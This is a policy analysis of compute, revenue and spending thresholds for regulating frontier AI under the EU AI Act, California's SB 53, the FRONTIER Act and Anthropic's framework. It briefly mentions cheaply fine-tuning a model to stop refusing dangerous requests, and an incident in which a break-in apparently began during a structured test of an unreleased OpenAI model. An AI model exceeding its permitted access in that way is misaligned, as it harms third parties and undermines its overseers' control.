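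A regulator can also check compute without seeing trade secrets. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without looking at the customer's data or code. Heim and Koessler agree with Belfield that a high threshold spares small developers, since compute costs money.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. It predicts loss, loss predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect and the errors add up. Some abilities appear to jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and accept that it could become a worse one. They were replying partly to Hooker, who questioned in a 2024 paper whether compute tracks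 risk at all and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

They would use the threshold only as a first filter, much as the Transformer article proposed, and let later tests determine which safeguards the law requires. They reason that a cheap but crude measure should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, and that expensive or lasting duties should depend on a more accurate one. A developer above the threshold would also take a few basic precautions from the start, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, and could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless.

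Other laws use similar thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. A platform that large is worth checking, though it isn't necessarily harmful.

The executive order fitted this scheme well, since it mostly required companies to report. The AI Act fits it less well, because developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must reduce risks as well as assess them. Heim and Koessler think the Act's codes of practice can fix this by making the required safeguards depend on test results.

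A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model, and later tests can't correct that mistake because the law doesn't require anyone to test a model below the threshold. The mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. If the threshold instead catches a harmless model, the tests should show that it is harmless, and the only loss is the money spent on the tests. The EU has a partial remedy for missed models. The European Commission says it can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on such things as capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no such provision.

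### Which operations count

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training, the main training run. They usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a procedure adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. A threshold can include or exclude the compute used in these later stages.

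Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because that is what the scaling laws they rely on describe. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so requiring them to recount after each round would create a lot of work for little benefit. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they would allow for this by setting the threshold lower.

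They wrote this shortly before OpenAI released its o1 models, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the argument that later training uses too little compute to matter has weakened.

Lawmakers chose the broader count. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly changes its parameters, as reinforcement learning does.

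The guidelines also cover synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. If a developer privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The model's attempts during reinforcement learning resemble synthetic data, so a cautious developer would presumably count those too. A developer that builds a model by combining the parameters of several others must add up the training compute of all of them.

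Providers can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly available
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers during training
- the training of a larger "parent" model used in distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs

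The last item matters most. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, then uses 5 × 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's outputs. Even if the small model gains much of the large one's ability, the company doesn't count the 5 × 10^25 toward the small model's total. It would count the compute used to generate the outputs if it kept them private, but that is usually far less.

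All operations count equally, whether the chip uses precise or rough number formats. Providers can use either of the two formulas, or another method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This margin is generous, but a stricter one would be hard to meet because providers must make their first estimate before pre-training begins.

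If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep counting operations. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of pre-training until the end of its use, however often its own developer updates it. For example, a company might use 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, release the model, and a year later plan another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25, so the company would have to notify the Commission even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

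The Commission says it will base its enforcement on these guidelines, so companies have a strong reason to follow them even though they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When another company modifies the model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that they did not train. If the law held each of them responsible for the result as though they had built the model from scratch, it would no longer apply to only a few developers.

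The European Commission avoids this with a one-third rule. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new version does too, and the company must notify the Commission. For Llama 3 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $18 million in chip rental on the assumptions above. A fine-tuning run that used 1% of the original compute would cost about half a million dollars and be far below the one-third threshold.

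Companies often don't know how much compute went into the model they are modifying. If they can't estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission believes few modifications currently qualify and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

The one-third rule is a guide, but the actual test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, notes that this requires a case-by-case assessment. A company can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with very little compute, and this may increase the risk more than using far more compute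 to teach it Portuguese. The test's wording could allow regulators to hold that company responsible, even though the modification would fall below the one-third threshold.

### Rebutting the EU presumption

In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut. To do so, it must submit arguments with its notification showing that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. California has no equivalent procedure for a model that crosses 10^26.

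The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. Suppose a European company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026. The model would probably score well below the leading American models on tests, and the company could submit its scores, or forecasts if training hasn't finished. The European Commission advises providers to add details of the model's design, data and training methods. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, which helps a company whose model is only just over it.

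A provider can't show that its model poses no systemic risk by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that is dangerous without safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. This seems right, because otherwise a developer could escape supervision by promising to do what the supervisor is supposed to check.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond.

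The Commission also expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced", and so as high-impact, to rise as models improve, even if the threshold stays at 10^25. Rebuttal could therefore spare some companies the effects of an outdated threshold, but each would have to make its own case, and the Commission would have to examine every one.

Even after a successful rebuttal, the Commission can designate the same model, for example because it has gained a very large number of users. The provider would then have to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and would need new reasons.

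## Why fixed compute thresholds lose accuracy

A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations becomes less accurate as the technology changes. Developers spend more on training, so more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer among the best and that legislators didn't mean to cover. Developers also find better training methods, so a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it, and the law misses some models that legislators wanted to regulate.

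Whether a threshold should still cover an old model depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators want to cover the frontier, a model that was impressive in 2025 and ordinary in 2027 should no longer be covered. If they want to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a model with that ability should stay covered, because it doesn't lose the ability when a rival releases something better.

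### How many models are above the line

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, reported that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and they knew of none above 10^26. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It put two above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), but thought the true figure for Opus 4 could be as low as 5 × 10^25. It gave no figure for several strong candidates, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

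The 33 models include GPT-4, which was two years old by then, and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The threshold that legislators set at the frontier in 2023 already covered models well behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the count to 2030. The method starts with the largest training run of each future year, which depends on how much the developer spends, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Epoch then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, estimates how many notable models will appear each year, and counts those above the line. It ran three scenarios:

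| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable models per year in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | About 80 | 528 |

The median scenario mostly extends past trends, including 4.6-fold annual growth in training compute. Epoch checked how much electricity each scenario implied and lowered the spending assumptions in the median and aggressive scenarios because the initial estimates were unreasonably high. Epoch counts only publicly known models that meet its notability test, and it counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry. A law that treated every variant separately would cover more models than Epoch counts.

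It is hard to tell which scenario is closest to reality. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Growth of 4.6 times a year would have produced a run of about 2.3 × 10^27 by July 2026. Developers may have slowed down, or they may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. Lack of disclosure is at least part of the explanation, since Epoch AI publishes ability scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but no training compute for any of them.

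The number of models also overstates the problem for a law that regulates companies. Thirty models above 10^26 could come from eight developers, and a developer that has already written a safety plan doesn't have to start again for its fifth model. The burden grows quickly only if many new companies cross the threshold. Even then, a revenue test can spare the smaller ones from the heavier duties, as it does in California. But a revenue test can't bring in companies that the compute threshold wrongly leaves out, because it only narrows the group above the threshold.

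### Better methods, less compute

Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor g every year. After t years, a developer needs the original compute divided by g^t. Here is what that does to a model that would have taken 10^26 operations with the methods of 2023:

| Year | If g = 3 | If g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
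| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Under the same rental assumptions, the cost falls from about $140 million in 2023 to about $5 million in 2026 if g is 3, or $650,000 if g is 6. Many startups could afford either, and by 2026 both versions are below the European and American thresholds.

The starting point is hypothetical, since nobody is known to have trained a model with 10^26 operations in 2023. A model of that ability might also be harmless. The arithmetic shows only that if the threshold marked a dangerous level of ability when the White House chose it, it no longer marks that level.

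Nobody knows g with much confidence. One rough estimate comes from comparing the training compute of two models with similar scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0 and used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 149.7 with 9.7 × 10^24. It used about a seventh of the compute eight and a half months later, which is equivalent to about a fifteenfold reduction a year. The same comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released ten months apart, gives about elevenfold a year.

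Both results are probably too high to use as g. They compare different companies, and the later developer may have trained partly on the outputs of other firms' models, so some of the compute saving may come from borrowing rather than a better method. The compute figures are also very rough. Under the labels in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "likely" estimate should be accurate within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If the true figure were a tenth of it, DeepSeek would have used more compute than OpenAI and there would be no saving.

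The rate also depends on which ability one measures. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the test. This isn't an estimate of g, because it measures the cost of answering questions and also reflects cheaper hardware. But the wide range suggests that one number may not describe progress at both mathematics and hacking.

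Even with these doubts, compute is plainly a poor way to rank recent models:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Confidence | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 143.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.2 |
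| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |

On these figures, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 are frontier models under the American definition, but GPT-5 isn't. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceeds the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores higher but is just under it. DeepSeek's compute estimate is much too rough to suggest that the company deliberately stayed below the threshold. The scores also have margins of error, most of which overlap, so the safest conclusion is that these five models are fairly close in ability although their compute differs by a factor of about 50.

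Epoch AI has judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. Its published estimates for the two, 6.6 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25, are too close to show which used more. Either way, OpenAI seems to have produced a better flagship model without a much larger training run.

A law that covers a company may still not cover its smaller models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models. A very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations wouldn't count as a frontier model, even if a large developer built it.

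### Ability without a large training run

General progress in methods lets all developers reach the same capability with less training compute. A developer can also reduce training compute by building on a model someone has already trained, or by using more compute later, when the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute each shortcut saves. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure this, so the estimates are only a guide.

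Distillation saves compute because the small model learns from thousands of the large model's finished solutions instead of working out from raw text how to solve problems. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. A developer that would have needed 5 × 10^26 operations might then need only 5 × 10^25, which is half the American threshold.

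New York's legislators anticipated this problem. Maldonado notes that the first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version dropped that provision.

A developer can also build a larger model by adding parameters to a trained one, arranging them so that the larger model keeps what the smaller one learned, and continuing training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the training compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch might take between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25. A law that requires developers to count the smaller model's training compute too, as SB 53 appears to, should close part of this gap.

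The last shortcut is to increase inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. The model might write a much longer chain of reasoning, or make a thousand attempts at a problem while another program picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26, at least on some tasks.

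This is expensive, but the expense may not be enough to deter misuse. Suppose an answer normally costs one cent. At 1,000 times the compute it costs $10, which is too much for a free chatbot but affordable for a criminal looking for a flaw in a bank's software. The method also works best when a program can check the answers, which is often possible for software attacks because an attempt to break in either succeeds or fails. Capacity for this kind of work is growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of inference for AI agents that the world's chips can support grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

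Large companies have another advantage that the threshold doesn't measure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best way to train a model before they commit to a costly run. The EU's count excludes this research, so a company could use 10^27 operations to learn how to train a model well and then train it with 5 × 10^25. The article adds that some people blame Grok 4's unremarkable performance on a lack of the improvements that other companies had found through such experiments.

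### Specialized biology models

A biology model can fall outside California's law and the FRONTIER Act however much compute its developer uses, because both cover only foundation models. A model that learns only from viral genomes and designs only proteins is arguably too narrow to be one, although someone might use it to make a pathogen more dangerous.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. So even if legislators rewrote the definition to include specialized models, a threshold of 10^26 would cover no biology models. They would need a separate, much lower threshold, like the 10^23 in President Biden's order.

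### Hooker's critique, two years on

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made several of these points in mid-2024 in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her case: the link between training compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also argued that thresholds ignore what happens after training, when developers and users get better results from a model without adding to the training compute that thresholds measure.

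Her point about inference has held up very well. She wrote before OpenAI released o1, and within months the leading developers were selling models that give better answers when they reason for longer. The table of recent models supports her claim about instability, as far as such rough estimates can.

Training compute may still matter at the very top. Epoch AI's ability index in September 2026 ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol third with 162. All three come from companies that can afford enormous training runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 16 points behind the leader. That fits the view that large runs still reach new capabilities first and cheaper models follow. But these companies could also be ahead because of their researchers, experiments or spending on inference, and outsiders can't tell these explanations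 apart without compute figures for the models.

Hooker's critique did not persuade legislators in California, New York or Illinois, which all enacted the 10^26 threshold after she published it. Some researchers who share her concerns still want to keep thresholds. Ansari calls them a useful pre-screen that is insufficient on its own, and Heim and Koessler similarly view compute as a first filter.

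### Who can move the line

The obvious remedy is to change the number from time to time. The three main instruments give that power to different people:

| Instrument | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | None fixed |
| SB 53 | California legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology | Up or down | Yearly assessment, the first due by 1 January 2027 |
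| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | Up only | Review at least every two years |

The EU formally has the most flexible arrangement. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms or hardware improve, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators. But the Act sets no formula or timetable for these changes, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so they happen only when the Commission decides to act. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would match the American threshold and exclude many older models, but it might also exclude GPT-5.

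California's arrangement is slower, and the legislature can ignore the Department of Technology's advice. If the department recommends a lower threshold, the companies it would newly cover have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary contradictory instructions. The official must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill authorizes only increases. If the official concluded that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they could only leave the threshold unchanged and ask Congress to change the law.

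The restriction assures startups that no official will extend the law to them by regulation. Any increase applies only to future obligations, at least 180 days after the final rule appears. A bill with this restriction can also win votes that a more open-ended one would lose. But without Congress, officials can correct the law only for covering too much, and each increase would exempt more capable models.

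### Other ways to draw it

Counting compute more fully addresses some loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer might keep pre-training below the threshold and then fine-tune heavily, because Biden's order didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines already count it, and the FRONTIER Act would too, so that loophole is mostly closed.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, is harder to account for. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses another model. With the full adjustment, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations on a larger model's outputs would count as 5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. The adjustment would be too generous for some models and too harsh for others. It would also rely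 on developers to disclose the reuse, and a company that had copied a rival's model without permission would be unlikely to do so. Ansari observes that governments already rely on developers to report their own compute and have no independent technical means of checking it.

Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to consider inference compute. But a developer can't know before training how much inference compute its customers will use, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for as long as they like. Ansari therefore looks for controls at the point of use, such as monitoring by cloud companies. He finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms could build on technology already in commercial use, but that none would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

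Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example one-tenth of the largest training run so far. This keeps the group small. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 would reach one-tenth of that year's largest run, while 235 would have passed 10^26 by then. Grok 4 is the largest known run, so the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run is awkward in practice because a company's duties would depend on what its rivals do. One very large and wasteful run could raise the threshold and exempt every other developer, however capable their models. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly do not disclose. A rising threshold would also miss more of the cheap, capable models below it.

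The remaining option is to define the category by what models can do. Maldonado, who thinks the existing numbers have no strong technical basis, wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's testing center, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This targets the right thing, but developers would learn whether the law covers them only after training, and the answer would depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI, for example, ranks GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 in general ability and mathematics but below it in software engineering. A cutoff on the general index would also leave close cases uncertain, since the likely range for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score is about 147 to 157.

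California came close to a compromise in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an earlier draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have kept the required ability fixed while the compute needed to reach it fell. Transformer called this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge" but thought a fast-moving industry might need one. The clause would have been hard to apply. The first model known to have exceeded 10^26 operations, Grok 3, didn't appear until February 2025, so in 2024 nobody had a model to compare with. A startup would also have had to guess how good its own model would be. The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill, and SB 53 doesn't include it.

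## Thresholds based on revenue and spending

Training compute does not measure the size of the company that built a model. Two companies can each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations even if one has forty employees and no customers and the other sells advertising worldwide. Legislators who use a compute threshold therefore often add a test based on revenue or spending, so that smaller companies have lighter duties or none.

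A threshold can be based on the cost of a training run, the company's revenue, or its total spending on AI. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the dollar figure, because a company can be large by one measure and small by another.

### The cost of a training run

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the cost test because critics expected that, as computing got cheaper, a threshold based on operations alone would come to cover far more than frontier models.

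On the rental assumptions used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. At that price, any model over the compute threshold would also have exceeded the bill's $100 million cost threshold, so the cost test would have made no difference. But if the price fell below $1.44 an hour, a developer could exceed the compute threshold without being covered. The bill would have covered only models that took more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations at $1 an hour, or 2.9 × 10^26 at 50 cents. A cost test therefore raises the effective compute threshold as chips get cheaper, without any amendment to the law.

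A spending threshold helps if the worry is that the law will cover too many ordinary models. It doesn't account for better training methods, so a dangerous model that costs $5 million to train is below both thresholds.

A threshold based on spending also requires a way to calculate what the computing cost. A startup that rents chips has an invoice, but Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centers, so its cost per run depends on how its accountants divide up the cost of the buildings and equipment. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, avoids this problem by pricing every developer's computing in the same way. It would apply to AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at the U.S. market price of cloud computing, which the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine.

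New York's legislators also used a cost test in an earlier version of the RAISE Act. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, recalls the figures in the firm's conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?* as $5 million for a single model and $100 million for all of a company's training. He points out that some such tests don't limit the period over which total spending is counted. A laboratory that spent $10 million a year would reach $100 million after ten years without ever having been near the frontier. The final RAISE Act follows California's definitions instead.

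Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, estimate that as much as 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, from preparing data, writing software and running experiments. If they are right, a company whose final run costs $100 million may have spent $1 billion in total. So a threshold of $100 million for one run and a threshold of $1 billion for all AI research might cover similar companies.

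### Revenue

California classifies a frontier developer as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year (DLA Piper, 2025). The test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the intended targets as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", who use an extraordinary amount of compute and also exceed the revenue threshold.

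Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI research in a subsidiary that sells nothing. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. If a supermarket chain with $600 million in revenue owns a small AI laboratory that has trained a frontier model, the laboratory is a large frontier developer. If the chain invests in the laboratory but doesn't control it, the chain's revenue doesn't count.

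A revenue threshold is easy to administer. Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts, auditors check it, and a regulator can read it without knowing anything about AI. Revenue is also a rough sign that a company can afford lawyers and safety staff. But a company with $600 million in revenue may be losing money, and a company with no revenue may have $5 billion from investors.

A revenue threshold also lags behind a company's growth. A company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then, it could train and release several models under only the lighter duties.

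Inflation has the opposite effect, gradually lowering a fixed dollar threshold in real terms. At 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money. California's legislature could correct for this. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations also cover the definition of a large frontier developer.

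A law can count only revenue from AI, which leaves out sales from unrelated businesses such as groceries. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and counts only revenue from the covered technology. To be covered, a company would have to offer the technology to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one particular system, a system released in January would have earned nothing the year before, and the bill wouldn't cover it until the following January at the earliest. The text could be clearer, and the drafters may have meant revenue from all of a company's covered systems together.

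The bill also leaves out systems that a company uses only in-house, because it covers only technology offered to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the break-in began during a structured test, which the bill also excludes. The Secretary could fix part of this, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

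### Spending on AI

A test based on AI spending would cover a company that builds powerful models but sells nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold, $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research, includes planned spending, so it avoids the delay of a test based on last year's revenue. A new laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors and planned to spend half of it on such research by December would be covered from the start.

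They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier and the amounts they spend change more slowly than the models do. Legislators who know little about machine learning can also follow a company's budget more easily than the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

But it isn't always obvious what counts as AI spending. An engineer at a social media company might spend half her time on a chatbot and half on the software that ranks posts. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, only the chatbot half of her salary would clearly count, since ranking posts isn't a general-purpose task. The company would decide how to account for her time, and an outsider would struggle to check.

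The FRONTIER Act, which has been before the U.S. House of Representatives since July, has a wider definition. It counts costs that a company pays or incurs for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any AI, not just general-purpose AI. A carmaker's work on self-driving software would count, as would the social media company's ranking software, though neither company would be a frontier developer unless it had also trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The list doesn't include the cost of running a finished model for customers, so a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two uses.

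The bill also counts spending regardless of how a company accounts for it. A company that buys $1 billion of chips for training can normally spread the expense over several years in its accounts, but the bill counts the whole $1 billion at once.

The main weakness of a spending test is that spending, like compute, is only an indirect measure of danger. A company that builds a capable model cheaply, perhaps by training it on another company's outputs, may stay far below $1 billion, while a wasteful company may cross the threshold even if its models are weak.

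### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines revenue and AI spending. A frontier developer has to pass both tests to enter a higher tier, and both cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates:

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

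The thresholds look higher than they are because they are 36-month totals. For a large frontier developer, they average about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of AI spending a year. That is a thirtieth of California's revenue threshold and a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. For a very large frontier developer, they average about $1.7 billion of revenue and $3.3 billion of spending a year.

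Developers would recalculate the totals on the first day of each month. A new laboratory that spends $800 million a year would reach $1 billion after 15 months. If it also had enough revenue, it would become a large frontier developer at the start of the next month. The long period also keeps a company in its tier for a while after it cuts spending. A company with billions in revenue that spent $12 billion on AI in one year and nothing afterwards could remain a very large frontier developer for about two more years.

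The sponsors' June draft, which had a revenue test of $500 million a year, was closer to California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft's frontier provisions closely tracked those of the states. The version introduced in July relies mainly on spending, and Rep. Trahan's office describes the higher tiers as "keyed to" spending. The lower tier still has a revenue requirement, but it is so small that almost any company with a successful product would meet it.

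### Anthropic's "either/or" test

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. To be covered, they must also train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in American state laws.

Anthropic's earlier proposal set the threshold at about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital expenditure, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The newer version raises the revenue figure fivefold and counts only revenue from AI. It also leaves out capital expenditure, so a company no longer qualifies by building data centers for other developers. Anthropic would be covered under either version. The company has since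 shared a draft bill based on the framework with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A law that joins two tests with "or" covers more companies than one that joins them with "and", because a company must fall below both thresholds to be exempt. This suits a legislator who is most worried about missing a dangerous developer, while one who is most worried about burdening companies that can't afford to comply would be better served by "and".

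### Four invented developers

Suppose four companies have each trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The first is a laboratory that has plenty of money from investors but sells nothing. The second is a startup that has a popular product and spends five times what it earns. The third is a retailer that built its model to run its warehouses and answer customers' questions, and doesn't sell it. The fourth is a giant company that earns $10 billion of its revenue from AI. Their revenue and spending have been the same for three years, none has affiliates, and all their AI spending counts under each definition.

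| Developer | Revenue per year | AI spending per year | SB 53 | Anthropic's test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | $2 billion | Frontier developer only | Covered | Frontier developer only |
| Startup | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer only | Covered | Large |
| Retailer | $40 billion | $400 million | Large | Not covered | Large |
| Giant | $100 billion | $20 billion | Large | Covered | Very large |

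SB 53 measures size only by revenue, so the retailer counts as large but the laboratory doesn't, although the laboratory spends five times as much on AI. A company classed as "frontier developer only" still has the lighter duties. Anthropic's test has no lower tier, so a company that doesn't meet it has no duties.

Under Anthropic's test, the laboratory and the startup both qualify through spending. The retailer does not qualify because it spends less than $1 billion a year and sells no AI. But if its model recommends products and customers buy $600 million more of them, a strict regulator might count the extra sales as "AI-derived revenue". Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording avoids this ambiguity because it counts only spending, and it would cover the same three companies.

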